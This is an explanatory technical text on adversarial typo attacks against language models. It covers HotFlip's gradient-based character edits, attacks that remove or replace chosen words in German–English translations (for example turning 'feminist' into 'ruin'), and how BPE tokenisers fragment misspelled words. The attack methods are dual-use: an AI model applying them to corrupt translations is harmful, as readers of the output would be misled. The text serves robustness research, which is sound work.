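The charCNN component makes such changes of slope likely because it keeps only the strongest response of each filter within a word. Suppose a filter's response is 0.8 at one stretch of letters and 0.7 at another. Only the 0.8 reaches the rest of the network, so the gradient through this filter is zero for letters that are only in the other stretch. A flip that raised the weaker response from 0.7 to 0.95 would raise the filter's output to 0.95, but the estimate leaves this out.

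The log-loss itself is also nonlinear. Suppose the model has only two candidates for the next word, and let z be the correct word's score minus the other's, before the network turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z is 4.6, the correct word has a probability of 99%, and the loss at first rises by only about 0.01 for each unit that z falls. An edit that lowers z by 6 makes the wrong word more likely and raises the loss by about 1.6, whereas the straight-line estimate of the rise is 0.06.

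This curve bends upwards everywhere, so a straight line always underestimates the harm from a given fall in z. That may partly explain why the true losses on German sentences were more spread out than the estimates. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to the linear approximation in general and do not break it down further.

An output word that the model predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If two edits both act on that word, both scores shrink, and HotFlip can still rank them in the right order. But a translation has many output words, and HotFlip's scores give more weight to those the model is unsure about. HotFlip may therefore rank an edit too low if its main effect would be to overturn a confident prediction.

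### Edits that HotFlip misses

When very few edits are allowed, an experimenter can run the model on every permitted combination and compare the worst result with what HotFlip found. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for classifiers of news articles and of sentences from film reviews. They limited the number of combinations by allowing each letter to change only to one neighbouring key, but the longest news text still needed 722 runs of the model for a single flip and 260,282 for up to two. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) made the same comparison in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* for other edits on the same two kinds of text, and restricted the edits in news articles to the first 30 or 35 characters.

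The table gives the percentage of texts that a normally trained classifier still labels correctly. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of breakable texts that HotFlip broke.

| Source | Text | Edits allowed, up to | Clean | HotFlip | Every edit tried | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | News | 2 flips | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 58% |
| Huang | Reviews | 3 flips | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 62% |
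| Zhang | News | 2 swaps, 2 flips | 87.5 | 71.5 | 60.1 | 58% |
| Zhang | News | 2 deletions, 2 flips | 87.5 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 34% |
| Zhang | News | 2 insertions, 2 flips | 87.5 | 79.1 | 59.0 | 29% |
| Zhang | Reviews | 1 swap, 1 flip | 77.0 | 36.5 | 23.0 | 75% |
| Zhang | Reviews | 1 deletion, 1 flip | 77.0 | 50.7 | 25.8 | 51% |
| Zhang | Reviews | 1 insertion, 1 flip | 77.0 | 51.0 | 24.4 | 49% |

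HotFlip failed to find a successful attack for 25% to 71% of the texts where some permitted combination of edits would have worked. It did worst when the edits included insertions or deletions. These shift many letters at once, so the cause may be that the estimate gets worse with longer steps, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this.

Some of the missed attacks needed only one flip. In the review "you've seen them a million times", changing *seen* to *sern* changed the classification from negative to positive, yet HotFlip found no successful attack with up to three flips. Because one flip was enough, a limited search for combinations cannot explain the failure, and the gradient must have ranked that flip too low. Another missed edit changed *your* to *tour*, which is a real word and would have broken Ebrahimi and colleagues' vocabulary rule. Some of the gap may therefore come from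 edits that their version of HotFlip would not have allowed.

These classifiers are small, and the budgets are far below the 10% of characters in the original news attack, where HotFlip had many more chances to succeed. The comparison still matters to anyone testing a model with HotFlip, because the attack can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it is robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy under HotFlip is always at least as high as its accuracy under the worst permitted edits.

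Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, computes the true loss at every stage instead of using the gradient. It puts a test symbol at each position in turn to find where the model is most sensitive, then runs the model on every possible edit at those positions. This takes many more forward passes than HotFlip, but it needs no gradient for individual letters, so it also works on models that take subwords as input.

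## How HotFlip breaks a translation, or removes or replaces a word in it

HotFlip looks for the edit that raises a loss the most, so an attacker can change the goal by changing the loss. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked translation models in three ways. Their untargeted attack makes the whole translation worse, their controlled attack removes one chosen word from it, and their targeted attack replaces one word with another.

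The charCNN models translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their training sets range from 122,000 sentence pairs (Czech) to 235,000 (French), and each test set has about 1,100 sentences. The models output whole English words from a vocabulary of 49,000 to 69,000 words. In the attacks below, they use greedy decoding. With beam search, a correct gradient would also have to pass through the competing partial translations, which takes more computation.

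### Three losses

The log-loss from the first section adds up one term for every word of the correct translation. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the whole sum, while a controlled attacker tries to raise only the term for the unwanted word, yₜ. A targeted attacker wants to replace yₜ with a specific word, y′ₜ, and so tries to lower the loss for y′ₜ, which raises the probability the model gives that word.

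| Attack | Quantity the attacker maximises | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | J(x, y) | finds the correct translation improbable |
| Controlled | J(x, yₜ) | finds one word of it improbable |
| Targeted | −J(x, y′ₜ) | finds the substitute probable |

The minus sign in the last row lets the attacker use the same search for all three goals, because lowering a number is the same as raising its negative. For a flip from a to b, it reverses the subtraction in HotFlip's score:

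score(a → b) = ∂J(x, y′ₜ)/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ − ∂J(x, y′ₜ)/∂xᵢⱼ⁽ᵇ⁾.

The choice of loss can change which edit an attacker prefers. Suppose one edit raises the loss of the whole sentence by 5, but only 0.1 of this comes from the word *not*. Another raises it by 2, almost all of it from *not*. An untargeted attacker prefers the first edit, and a controlled attacker who wants to remove *not* prefers the second.

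When the attack targets a single word, HotFlip scores every edit by its effect on that word. This also avoids the problem, described in the previous section, that HotFlip tends to neglect words the model predicts with near certainty.

The experimenter does not have to specify which source word produces the unwanted English word, because the gradient is largest for the letters that affect that word most. But neither single-word loss includes the rest of the translation, so the search does not favour edits that leave the other words alone, and the experimenter has to check afterwards whether they changed.

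### Breaking the whole translation

In the untargeted test, the attacker edits every word once, all at once. The first row of the table shows the BLEU scores on clean text. Each cell below it shows the score after edits chosen by gradient, then the score after random edits of the same kind. The clean scores come from beam search and the others from greedy decoding, so the drops from the clean scores are only approximate.

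| Edit in every word | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 37.54 | 31.81 | 26.44 |
| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

Random flips reduce the German score to 6.87 and chosen flips to 4.50, so random flips cause about nine-tenths as large a drop. Random swaps lower the score slightly more than chosen ones in German and Czech, although differences of about 0.2 points mean little when the translations are this bad.

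The gradient helps most with flips, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute to the number of possible edits. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, a six-letter word has 354 possible flips but only five possible swaps, so a random swap is the best one a fifth of the time. This can't be the whole explanation, because there are even more possible insertions than flips, and random insertions do almost as much harm as ones chosen with the gradient in French and German.

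They conclude that an untargeted attack on such a brittle system is a poor test of an attacker, and recommend attacks with a specific goal. The test's design may also hide some of the gradient's advantage, because HotFlip chooses each edit as if the rest of the sentence were intact, but here all the other words change too.

Ebrahimi's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, describes an earlier untargeted attack that made far fewer edits. The models translated between German and English and were trained on about 800,000 sentence pairs. The attacker could change at most 10% of the characters, with at most one edit per word, and stopped once the BLEU score fell by a set amount. HotFlip lowered the score by at least one point in about 90% of cases. It changed fewer than 3% of the characters on average, and 60% of the successful examples contained only one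 edit.

Random edits often succeeded too. In the same kind of test on the news classifier from the previous section, random edits caused an error in only 2.7% of cases. Ebrahimi attributes this to a classifier producing a single label, whereas a translation has many words that can change. The required drop of one point is also small.

Some of these untargeted edits, chosen only to lower the score, produced fluent sentences with a different meaning. Inserting one letter into *Russland* ("Russia") to make *RusslaFnd* changed the translation from "Local media blamed Russia for the incident" to "Local media were responsible for the incident". In another sentence, changing *Millionen* ("million") to *Millioden* turned compensation of 350 million into 350 billion. The second error is easier to understand, because the German for "billion", *Milliarden*, also ends in *-den*.

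### Removing one word

The total loss does not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that translating "good morning" as "attack them" is much worse than translating it as "fish bicycle". A controlled attack lets the attacker target a specific word. It could remove "not" or "joked" to change the meaning, or protect privacy by making a sensitive detail harder to translate.

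A successful attack should remove the word and leave the rest of the translation as it was. To measure this, they compare three translations. T is the model's translation of the clean source, T_adv is its translation of the altered source, and T_p is the ideal result, in which the unknown-word symbol UNK replaces the chosen word and nothing else changes. The attack succeeds if

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α.

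The threshold α sets how much of the translation must stay the same. T replaces the human reference, so the attacker is not penalised for errors the model already made on the clean sentence.

In this example, the attacker wants to remove "Japan" from the translation of the Tokyo sentence in the first section. T is "the Prime Ministers of India and Japan met in Tokyo". The table uses the standard form of BLEU, which compares sequences of one to four words. The altered translations are invented.

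| Translation after the attack | BLEU against T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| the Prime Ministers of India and UNK met in Tokyo | 65.8 | 1.00 |
| the Prime Ministers of India and Jordan met in Tokyo | 65.8 | 1.00 |
| the Prime Ministers of India and Jordan met in Paris | 58.1 | 0.88 |
| the Prime Ministers of India met in Tokyo | 53.8 | 0.82 |

All four attacks succeed with α at 0.8, and only the first two succeed with α at 0.9. An attacker would perhaps prefer the last translation, since it no longer refers to Japan, but it has the lowest ratio because BLEU penalises the shorter sentence. The ratio therefore measures how much of the original wording remains, which is not quite the same as how convincing the translation is.

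The formula also needs a separate check that the word is gone. Without one, an attack that changed nothing would easily count as a success, because T scores 100 against itself, which would make the ratio 1.52.

For the controlled attack, HotFlip uses the greedy search from the previous section and may edit up to 20% of the characters. The random attacker picks one of the four kinds of edit with equal probability and applies it at a random place. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted the success rate against α, and HotFlip succeeded much more often than random edits in all three languages. It also needed fewer edits and fewer runs of the model.

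| Source | Edits, HotFlip | Edits, random | Queries, HotFlip | Queries, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts are averages over the attacks that removed the word, regardless of how bad the rest of the translation was. The query counts include failed attacks and appear to be totals for the whole test set, because this search runs the model only about once per edit. For German, those totals work out to about two runs per sentence for HotFlip and seven for random edits. But HotFlip also has to compute and sort gradients, so the two attacks take about the same time.

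If the query counts are totals, random edits must usually have removed the word as well. A German sentence of 100 characters allows 20 edits, so the average would be higher than seven runs if the attacker had used up the whole budget without success on more than a few sentences. HotFlip's main advantage would then be that it leaves more of the sentence intact, because it needs two edits rather than six or seven.

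This is much better evidence that choosing edits by gradient matters than the untargeted test was. However, the random attacker has to find both the right word and the right letter, and most random edits land in other words. An attacker who knows some German could guess that *Japans* produces "Japan" and make random edits only there. The experiment does not include one, so it cannot show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right letter.

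An attacker can change one output word and leave the others unchanged, even though each word depends on the whole source sentence. Ebrahimi suggests that attention makes this possible. The model learns which source word to draw on for each English word, so damage to one source word often affects only one word of the translation.

### Replacing one word

A targeted attack uses the same success formula, but in the ideal translation T_p the substitute replaces the original word. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the same budget but used a beam search of width 5, because this goal is harder to reach. A news classifier has only three wrong classes, and an attacker can often push a text into one of them, whereas the German–English model has about 66,000 output words, most of which are very improbable at any given place in a sentence.

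The model's own ranking therefore determines the substitute. At the position of the word under attack, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the substitute is the n-th most likely word. The easiest test uses the second most likely word, and a harder one uses the hundredth.

An invented example shows how fast the task gets harder. Suppose the model gives "therapist" a probability of 60%, the second word 20%, and the hundredth word 0.05%. The first word is three times as likely as the second and 1,200 times as likely as the hundredth, so to make them equally likely, the edits have to close a gap in log-loss of 1.1 for the second word and 7.1 for the hundredth. The hundredth word must also overtake the 98 words in between, many of which may gain probability when the source word becomes harder to recognise.

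HotFlip again did better than random edits, but it failed more often than it succeeded. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted success rates of at most 35% for French, 40% for German and 50% for Czech, even when the substitute was the second most likely word and α was low. With the hundredth most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth as high, or at most about 4% in German. An attacker who needs one particular word in the translation will therefore usually fail, unless the model already gives that word a high probability.

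Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* that existing test settings greatly overestimate the success of targeted attacks, and they propose a new setting.

### What the altered words look like

The examples in this table come from the paper and the thesis. Each edit count is the fewest edits needed to turn the original word into the altered one. The first example is a controlled attack and the others are targeted.

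| Source word | Altered word | Edits | Change in the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auguste | Afuiguste | 2 | Augustine → Rutgers |
| Psychotherapeut | Psy6hothearpeiut | 3 | therapist → psychopath |
| Feministin | FbeminisMin | 2 | feminist → ruin |
| System | Sysetm | 1 | system → scheme |
| seltenes ("rare") | zwelenems | 4 | rare → common |
| Wettbewerb | erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt | 14 | competition → throwaway |

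*Auguste* comes from a sentence about a woman who entered a medical institution in Frankfurt in 1901. The translation of the unaltered sentence calls her Augustine and wrongly gives the year as 1931 and the place as France. Inserting two letters to make *Afuiguste* changes her name in the translation to Rutgers and leaves the rest the same. A reader who sees only the English has no reason to suspect the name. A German reader would notice that *Afuiguste* is odd, but might not be able to recover the original, because the rest of the sentence gives no clue to the name.

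The attack on *Psychotherapeut* left the word readable, since most of its fifteen letters are still in order, but the 6 in the middle obviously doesn't belong in a German word. The sentence describes a man as a violin maker and psychotherapist. The model translated the clean version as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist", and the altered version as "a brick maker and a psychopath". The attack also changed the translation of the German word for "violin maker", which was the same in both versions.

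In the last example, a war "is no longer a competition between states" in the clean translation, but is "a throwaway planet between states" in the altered one. The substitute, "throwaway", was the hundredth most likely word. The BLEU ratio is 0.70, so the attack counts as a success at any threshold up to that value. But nobody could recognise *Wettbewerb* in *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt*, and the rest of the sentence does not help much because many other nouns would fit. The source has lost its original meaning, so the model has no correct translation of that word to produce.

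The limit on edits applies to the whole sentence. This sentence has 81 characters, so the attacker may make 16 edits and can put all of them into a single word. The earlier untargeted attack in Ebrahimi's thesis allowed only one edit per word, which makes it much harder to destroy a word.

At the other extreme, swapping two letters in *System* gives *Sysetm*, which looks like an ordinary typo that any German reader would understand. The translation changed from "there's no place in this system" to "there's no place in this scheme", which hardly changes the meaning. The second most likely word is often a near-synonym of the first, so some of the successes in the easier targeted test are probably harmless. Changing "rare" to "common" reverses the meaning of a sentence about autism, but that attack needed one edit to another word and four to *seltenes*, and few readers would recognise the result,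 *zwelenems*.

A targeted attack can sometimes do serious damage while leaving the source readable, as in the *Feministin* example. Two edits changed "feminist" to "ruin" in the translation and left the rest unchanged, for a BLEU ratio of 1.00. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often this happens. In their only reading test, people sorted news articles by topic, and Ebrahimi and colleagues leave for future work the question of which edits least affect a reader's understanding. The success rates for targeted attacks therefore include altered sentences that a German reader could not understand, and they overstate how often an attacker could mislead the model with a source text that still looks normal.

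## Why byte-pair encoding turns one wrong letter into several wrong tokens

The models that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked build each word's vector from its letters. Most current translation systems instead read subword tokens, which a program called a tokeniser produces by matching strings of letters against a fixed vocabulary. One wrong letter can stop a long string from matching, and the network then receives several short tokens in place of one familiar one. This fragmentation is easy to demonstrate, but it is harder to establish how much of the damage to a translation it causes.

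### Learning the merges

Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a data compression algorithm that repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of bytes with an unused byte. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to split words. Their program starts with a vocabulary of single characters and writes each word of the training text as a sequence of characters. It then repeatedly counts the pairs of neighbouring symbols within words and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary has one entry for each starting character and one for each merge.

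Suppose a training text contains *low* five times, *lower* four times, *her* twice and *lot* once. The pair l + o occurs ten times, more often than any other, so the program merges it first.

| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New symbol | *lower* after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 10 | lo | lo, w, e, r |
| 2 | lo + w | 9 | low | low, e, r |
| 3 | e + r | 6 | er | low, er |
| 4 | low + er | 4 | lower | lower |

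If the program starts with the 26 letters and stops here, its vocabulary has 30 entries. This example leaves out the special symbol that Sennrich and colleagues use to mark the end of each word. They used 59,500 merges for their German text.

To split new text, the program breaks each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. A translation model can therefore process words that never occurred in training. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, the program learns merges from *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, then splits the new word *lower* into *low* and *er*, which give a fair idea of its meaning.

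A misspelled word is also new to the program, which can't distinguish typos from rare words. It applies the same merges to both, even when the resulting pieces don't indicate the word's meaning.

### Splitting a misspelled word

The next table applies the four merges to *lower* and to four misspellings of it.

| Typed | Edit | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower | none | lower | 1 |
| lowerr | last letter doubled | lower, r | 2 |
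| lowre | last two letters swapped | low, r, e | 3 |
| lwer | *o* deleted | l, w, er | 3 |
| lpwer | *o* flipped to *p* | l, p, w, er | 4 |

In *lpwer*, the first merge fails because there is no *o* next to the *l*. The second merge needs the symbol *lo*, which the first would have made, so it fails too. The third merge still produces *er*. The fourth fails because *low* was never formed. One wrong letter has blocked three of the four merges, although only the first joins the replaced *o* to its neighbour. In *lowre*, the first two merges still work, so *low* survives.

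The number of pieces depends on how the program built the token. If a letter took part in d merges in building the token, flipping it undoes all d merges and leaves d intact pieces plus the wrong letter, or d + 1 tokens. The *o* of *lower* took part in three merges, so flipping it gives four tokens. The *r* took part in two, so *lowet* gives three tokens: *low*, *e* and *t*. A typo therefore produces the most tokens when it changes one of the letters that the program merged earliest, wherever that letter stands in the word.

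Longer tokens can break into more pieces. If byte-pair encoding built an eight-letter token by merging letters into pairs, pairs into fours, and the two fours into the whole, each letter took part in three merges, and flipping any one of them gives four tokens. If it built the token by adding one letter at a time, flipping either of the first two letters gives eight tokens, but flipping the last gives only two.

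Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of merges, so the leftover letters usually combine in some other way, which leaves fewer pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tokenisers split *doctor* and the typo *doctro*. GPT-4o's tokeniser has a single token for *doctor* but splits *doctro* into *doct* and *ro*. Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits *doctro* into *do*, *ct* and *ro*.

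The tokeniser of a model called Comma splits *doctor* into *do* and *ctor*, and the typo *doctro* into *doc* and *tro*. The typo swaps only the last two letters, but the boundary between the tokens also moves, so both tokens change. Each spelling still has two tokens, so counting tokens would not reveal the change.

### What the network receives

When a misspelling turns *lower* into *low*, *r* and *e*, the input loses the token for *lower* and the vector that training adjusted every time the word occurred. The network has to reconstruct the word from the three replacement tokens and the rest of the sentence.

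The vectors that replace it come from other words. Training sets the vector for *ro* from all the words in which the tokeniser produced that piece, few of which have anything to do with doctors. Sennrich and colleagues give an example of an error this can cause even without a typo. Their tokeniser split the name of the Norwegian dish *rakfisk* into *rak*, *f* and *isk*, and the model transliterated it into Russian as *prafisk*. They traced the error to training pairs such as *prakriti*, split as *p*, *rak*, *ri*, *ti* in Latin script and *pra*, *krit*, *i* in Russian. From such pairs the model had wrongly learned to write *rak* as *pra*.

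The input also becomes longer, and Sennrich and colleagues point out that this increases the distances over which a network has to pass information. Even deleting a letter can lengthen the input. For example, *lwer* has one fewer letter than *lower* but two more tokens.

Finally, the new combination of tokens is rare in the training text. A model can learn that *doct* followed by *ro* means *doctor*, but only from texts that contain this misspelling or similar ones. Very common typos may not fragment at all. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokeniser built from web text may well have a single token for *teh*. But an eight-letter word has 200 possible flips using lower-case letters alone, and most of them will appear rarely or never in the training text.

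In an extreme case, a typo produces a token that the model was never trained on. Sennrich and colleagues' program created the symbol *safeguar* on the way to *safeguard*, then merged every occurrence in the training text into the longer word. Leaving off the final *d* would produce this unused token. Sennrich and colleagues saw no such case in their test text, and suggest that the program could undo merges until only symbols from the model's training remain.

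### Counting the extra tokens

Peters and Martins measured fragmentation in four translation systems. OPUS is a collection of small transformers, each trained for a single pair of languages. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, used here in its 3.3-billion-parameter version. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. The table gives each system's fertility on English test sentences with and without keyboard typos. Fertility is the average number of tokens per word, where a word is anything between two spaces.

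| Tokeniser | Clean | Keyboard typos | Added per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.46 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 0.99 |

OPUS's tokeniser splits a 20-word English sentence into 25 tokens when it is clean and about 54 when it is misspelled. It produces among the fewest tokens per word on clean English and the most on misspelled English, which Peters and Martins take as a sign that the tokeniser itself is less robust. The pattern is similar in Portuguese, where OPUS rises from 1.29 to 2.62 tokens per word, while the other three start higher and end between 2.21 and 2.55.

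Fertility measures the number of tokens but not how many of the original ones remain after a misspelling. To measure that, Peters and Martins compared the tokens of clean and misspelled sentences with an F1 score. It combines the share of the misspelled sentence's tokens that were in the clean one with the share of the clean sentence's tokens that remain, and is 100 when nothing has changed. The clearest results are for Korean, whose written characters are blocks of several letters. Peters and Martins split the blocks into letters so that they could make typos in single keystrokes, and misspelled every word.

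| Tokeniser | Tokens per clean word | Swap | Deletion | Doubled letter | Keyboard flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.75 | 21.6 | 27.3 | 36.9 | 33.8 |
| NLLB | 2.03 | 27.6 | 35.1 | 45.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.17 | 39.5 | 52.3 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Tower | 6.37 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 74.8 | 71.9 |

The more finely a tokeniser splits clean Korean, the more of its tokens a typo leaves unchanged. Peters and Martins report that this pattern does not hold for the other languages they tested. Tower's tokeniser has few long Korean tokens, so it splits an average Korean word into more than six tokens, and a typo changes only some of them. The extra tokens make all Korean text slower to process.

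### Similar fragmentation, different losses

Fragmentation alone does not determine how badly a translation suffers. GPT-3.5's tokeniser adds about two-thirds as many tokens to a misspelled English word as OPUS's does, but Peters and Martins estimate that keyboard typos in every word would lower OPUS's score from English into French by about 73 COMET points, and GPT-3.5's by only about 8. NLLB's tokeniser adds the fewest tokens of the four, yet NLLB would lose about 25 points, three times as many as GPT-3.5.

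The comparison shows that a model can translate most words well even when they are badly fragmented, but not how much fragmentation harms any one system, because the systems also differ in size, design and training data.

The Korean results support the same conclusion. Tower keeps the most tokens under every kind of typo, but it never has the smallest loss when translating from Korean into English. NLLB keeps far fewer tokens but still loses less than Tower when the typos are swaps, deletions or doubled letters.

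Comparing two kinds of typo within one system is more informative, because the model and its tokeniser stay the same. Doubled letters and keyboard flips do nearly equal damage to the Korean tokens, but the estimated losses in translation quality are very different. For GPT-3.5, the token overlap is 65.5 with doubled letters and 62.8 with flips, while the estimated losses are 5.6 and 16.3 COMET points. For NLLB, the overlaps are 45.7 and 42.3, and the losses are 4.2 and 26.4 points.

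The likely reason is that doubling a letter keeps all the original letters in order, while a flip replaces one with a wrong letter. Token overlap is a rough measure, and the tokens that survive a doubled letter may be more useful. Still, tokenisation alone can't easily explain a sixfold difference in loss at almost the same overlap. The difference suggests that these models recover much of a word's spelling from its fragments, and fail more often when the spelling is ambiguous.

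### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenisers

To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same mixture of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. The models have the same architecture, and any token that appears in more than one vocabulary starts with the same vector in each. Each model uses the tokeniser of a well-known system, so the "GPT-4o" model below is a small new model that shares only its tokeniser with GPT-4o.

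The tests used multiple-choice questions rather than translation. Most of these are altered versions of 40 very easy items, such as "The capital of France is", which nearly all the models complete correctly. Native speakers wrote the alterations, which include typos, missing accents, dialect and text in decorative fonts. The loss is the fall in accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered questions.

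The noise questions contain keyboard errors, swapped or missing letters, removed spaces and scanning errors. Altıntaş and colleagues observe from these questions that tokenisers which keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenisers that use smaller pieces split the damaged word more consistently. The next table shows seven of the 14 models.

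| Tokeniser | Tokens per English word | Loss, English typos | Loss, all noise questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 4.40 | 17% | 18% |
| TokenMonster | 1.75 | 8% | 18% |
| Comma | 1.44 | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.26 | 8% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1.24 | 24% | 22% |
| Aya | 1.19 | 10% | 25% |
| mBERT | 1.15 | 11% | 24% |

The last column, which averages over all five languages, fits the observation fairly well. The three models with the smallest losses split words into comparatively small pieces, while Aya and mBERT, which keep most English words whole, have the largest losses.

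The results for English typos do not fit the fragmentation explanation. ByT5's tokeniser splits text into single bytes, so a typo cannot break a token into smaller ones, yet this model loses slightly more than the average of 15%. Aya and mBERT lose less than the average. Part of this is probably chance, because the English test has about 28 questions for each kind of alteration and a single answer moves the result by three or four percentage points.

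Across all the kinds of alteration, Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between fertility and performance. The TokenMonster model loses the least performance on average, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens drawn from English text only. Its tokeniser looks ahead before choosing a split and limits the number of ways the same word can be tokenised. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a space in front, but TokenMonster's unifies these variants. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that this consistency explains the model's robustness. But the model also has the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%.

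The models differ in how much text they trained on as well as in their tokenisers. All of them trained on the same number of tokens, which meant 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 gigabytes for the tokeniser that packs the most text into each token. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found the same pattern of robustness.

They also take the models' similar scores in bits per byte as a sign that all 14 are about equally well trained. This measure is a model's total log-loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, give reasons to doubt that inference. They show that the score depends on the tokeniser even in untrained models, where a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gives the best score on English text. Among trained models with 85 different tokenisers, the score was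 only weakly correlated with results on four standard tests.

Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute three myths about such measures and mention robustness to noise only in passing, as one of many properties a tokeniser can affect. Their criticism does not change the losses in the table, which are based on right and wrong answers, but it weakens the evidence that the 14 models are equally good in other respects.

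Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokeniser design matters more for robustness than model size or training length. They trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with Llama 3.2's tokeniser, and the average loss over all alterations was 26%, 26% and 22%. They found that size made little difference except on the noise questions, which contain the typos. Their conclusion therefore need not contradict Peters and Martins, whose large systems cope with typos far better than OPUS. It draws heavily on other alterations, such as decorative fonts, on which nearly all the models failed.

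### Correct spelling, unusual tokens

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can keep the spelling correct and change only the split. The word *cat* is normally one token, but the vocabulary also contains *c* and *at*, so a program can feed the model those two tokens instead. Standard BPE always splits a given word the same way, so the model will hardly ever have seen the alternatives in training.

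In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three language models on 20 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. In one condition they chose a split at random from all those finer than the normal one, and in the other they split the whole text into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random finer split | Single characters |
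|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting English into single characters produces more than four tokens per word, compared with the 2.2 to 2.7 that Peters and Martins measured after keyboard typos. Qwen still lost less than a tenth of its performance on text split this way. For a model like Qwen, the fragmentation that typos cause should therefore do little harm as long as the letters are right.

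OLMo did much worse, and the percentages of performance it retained overstate how well it coped. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. That is 42% of its original accuracy, but the questions mostly have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they split the text and found that performance generally fell as the number of tokens rose. Fragmentation is therefore harmful in itself, but the amount of harm differs greatly between models of similar size.

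The tolerance shows that language models learn much about how their tokens are spelled, although the table of vectors does not record the spelling. Models can sometimes use the letters better when they receive them one at a time. When Zheng and colleagues tested Llama on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, its accuracy rose from 66.5% with normal tokens to 73.5% with single characters.

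Zheng and colleagues then tested when in training this tolerance arises. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, fails almost completely. When the base versions of Llama and OLMo were given a question split into single characters, at most about 32% of the words they produced were among the 10,000 most common in English. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with the first round of instruction tuning, in which the model learns to answer requests.

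They argue that both kinds of model understand the fragmented text but treat it as misspelled. A base model continues in the same style, so it produces misspellings too. An instruction-tuned model has learned that its answer need not resemble the question.

In a translation model with a separate encoder, the output is always distinct from the source and in another language, so this failure may not arise. It is unclear whether such a model also has the tolerance, since none of the 20 tests involves translation. Sennrich and colleagues found that their models could handle words split more finely than necessary. One model correctly produced the German for "research" in two-letter pieces, although it left out "health" when translating "health research institutes". But that model had been trained on such pieces from the start, whereas a typo produces a split that is unfamiliar to the model.

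### How much depends on training

The best estimate for translation still comes from Heigold and colleagues' matched pair of German–English models, in which typos lowered the BPE model's BLEU score more than the character model's. If the difference is due to the source units, reading subwords accounts for about half of the BPE model's loss from swaps and two-fifths of its loss from flips. The character model, which had no subword tokens in its source, also lost the remaining amount. These were small recurrent networks, so the proportions may differ in a modern system.

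Some misspellings do harm without fragmenting the word. Altıntaş and colleagues changed *week* to *weak* in "The number of days in a week is". Each word is a single token, so the token count stays the same, yet 6 of the 14 models no longer chose the right answer. The model receives a normal token with the wrong meaning and has to rely on the rest of the sentence to detect the error. A finer tokeniser would not solve this, because even a person reading *w-e-a-k* letter by letter needs the context to see that the writer meant *week*.

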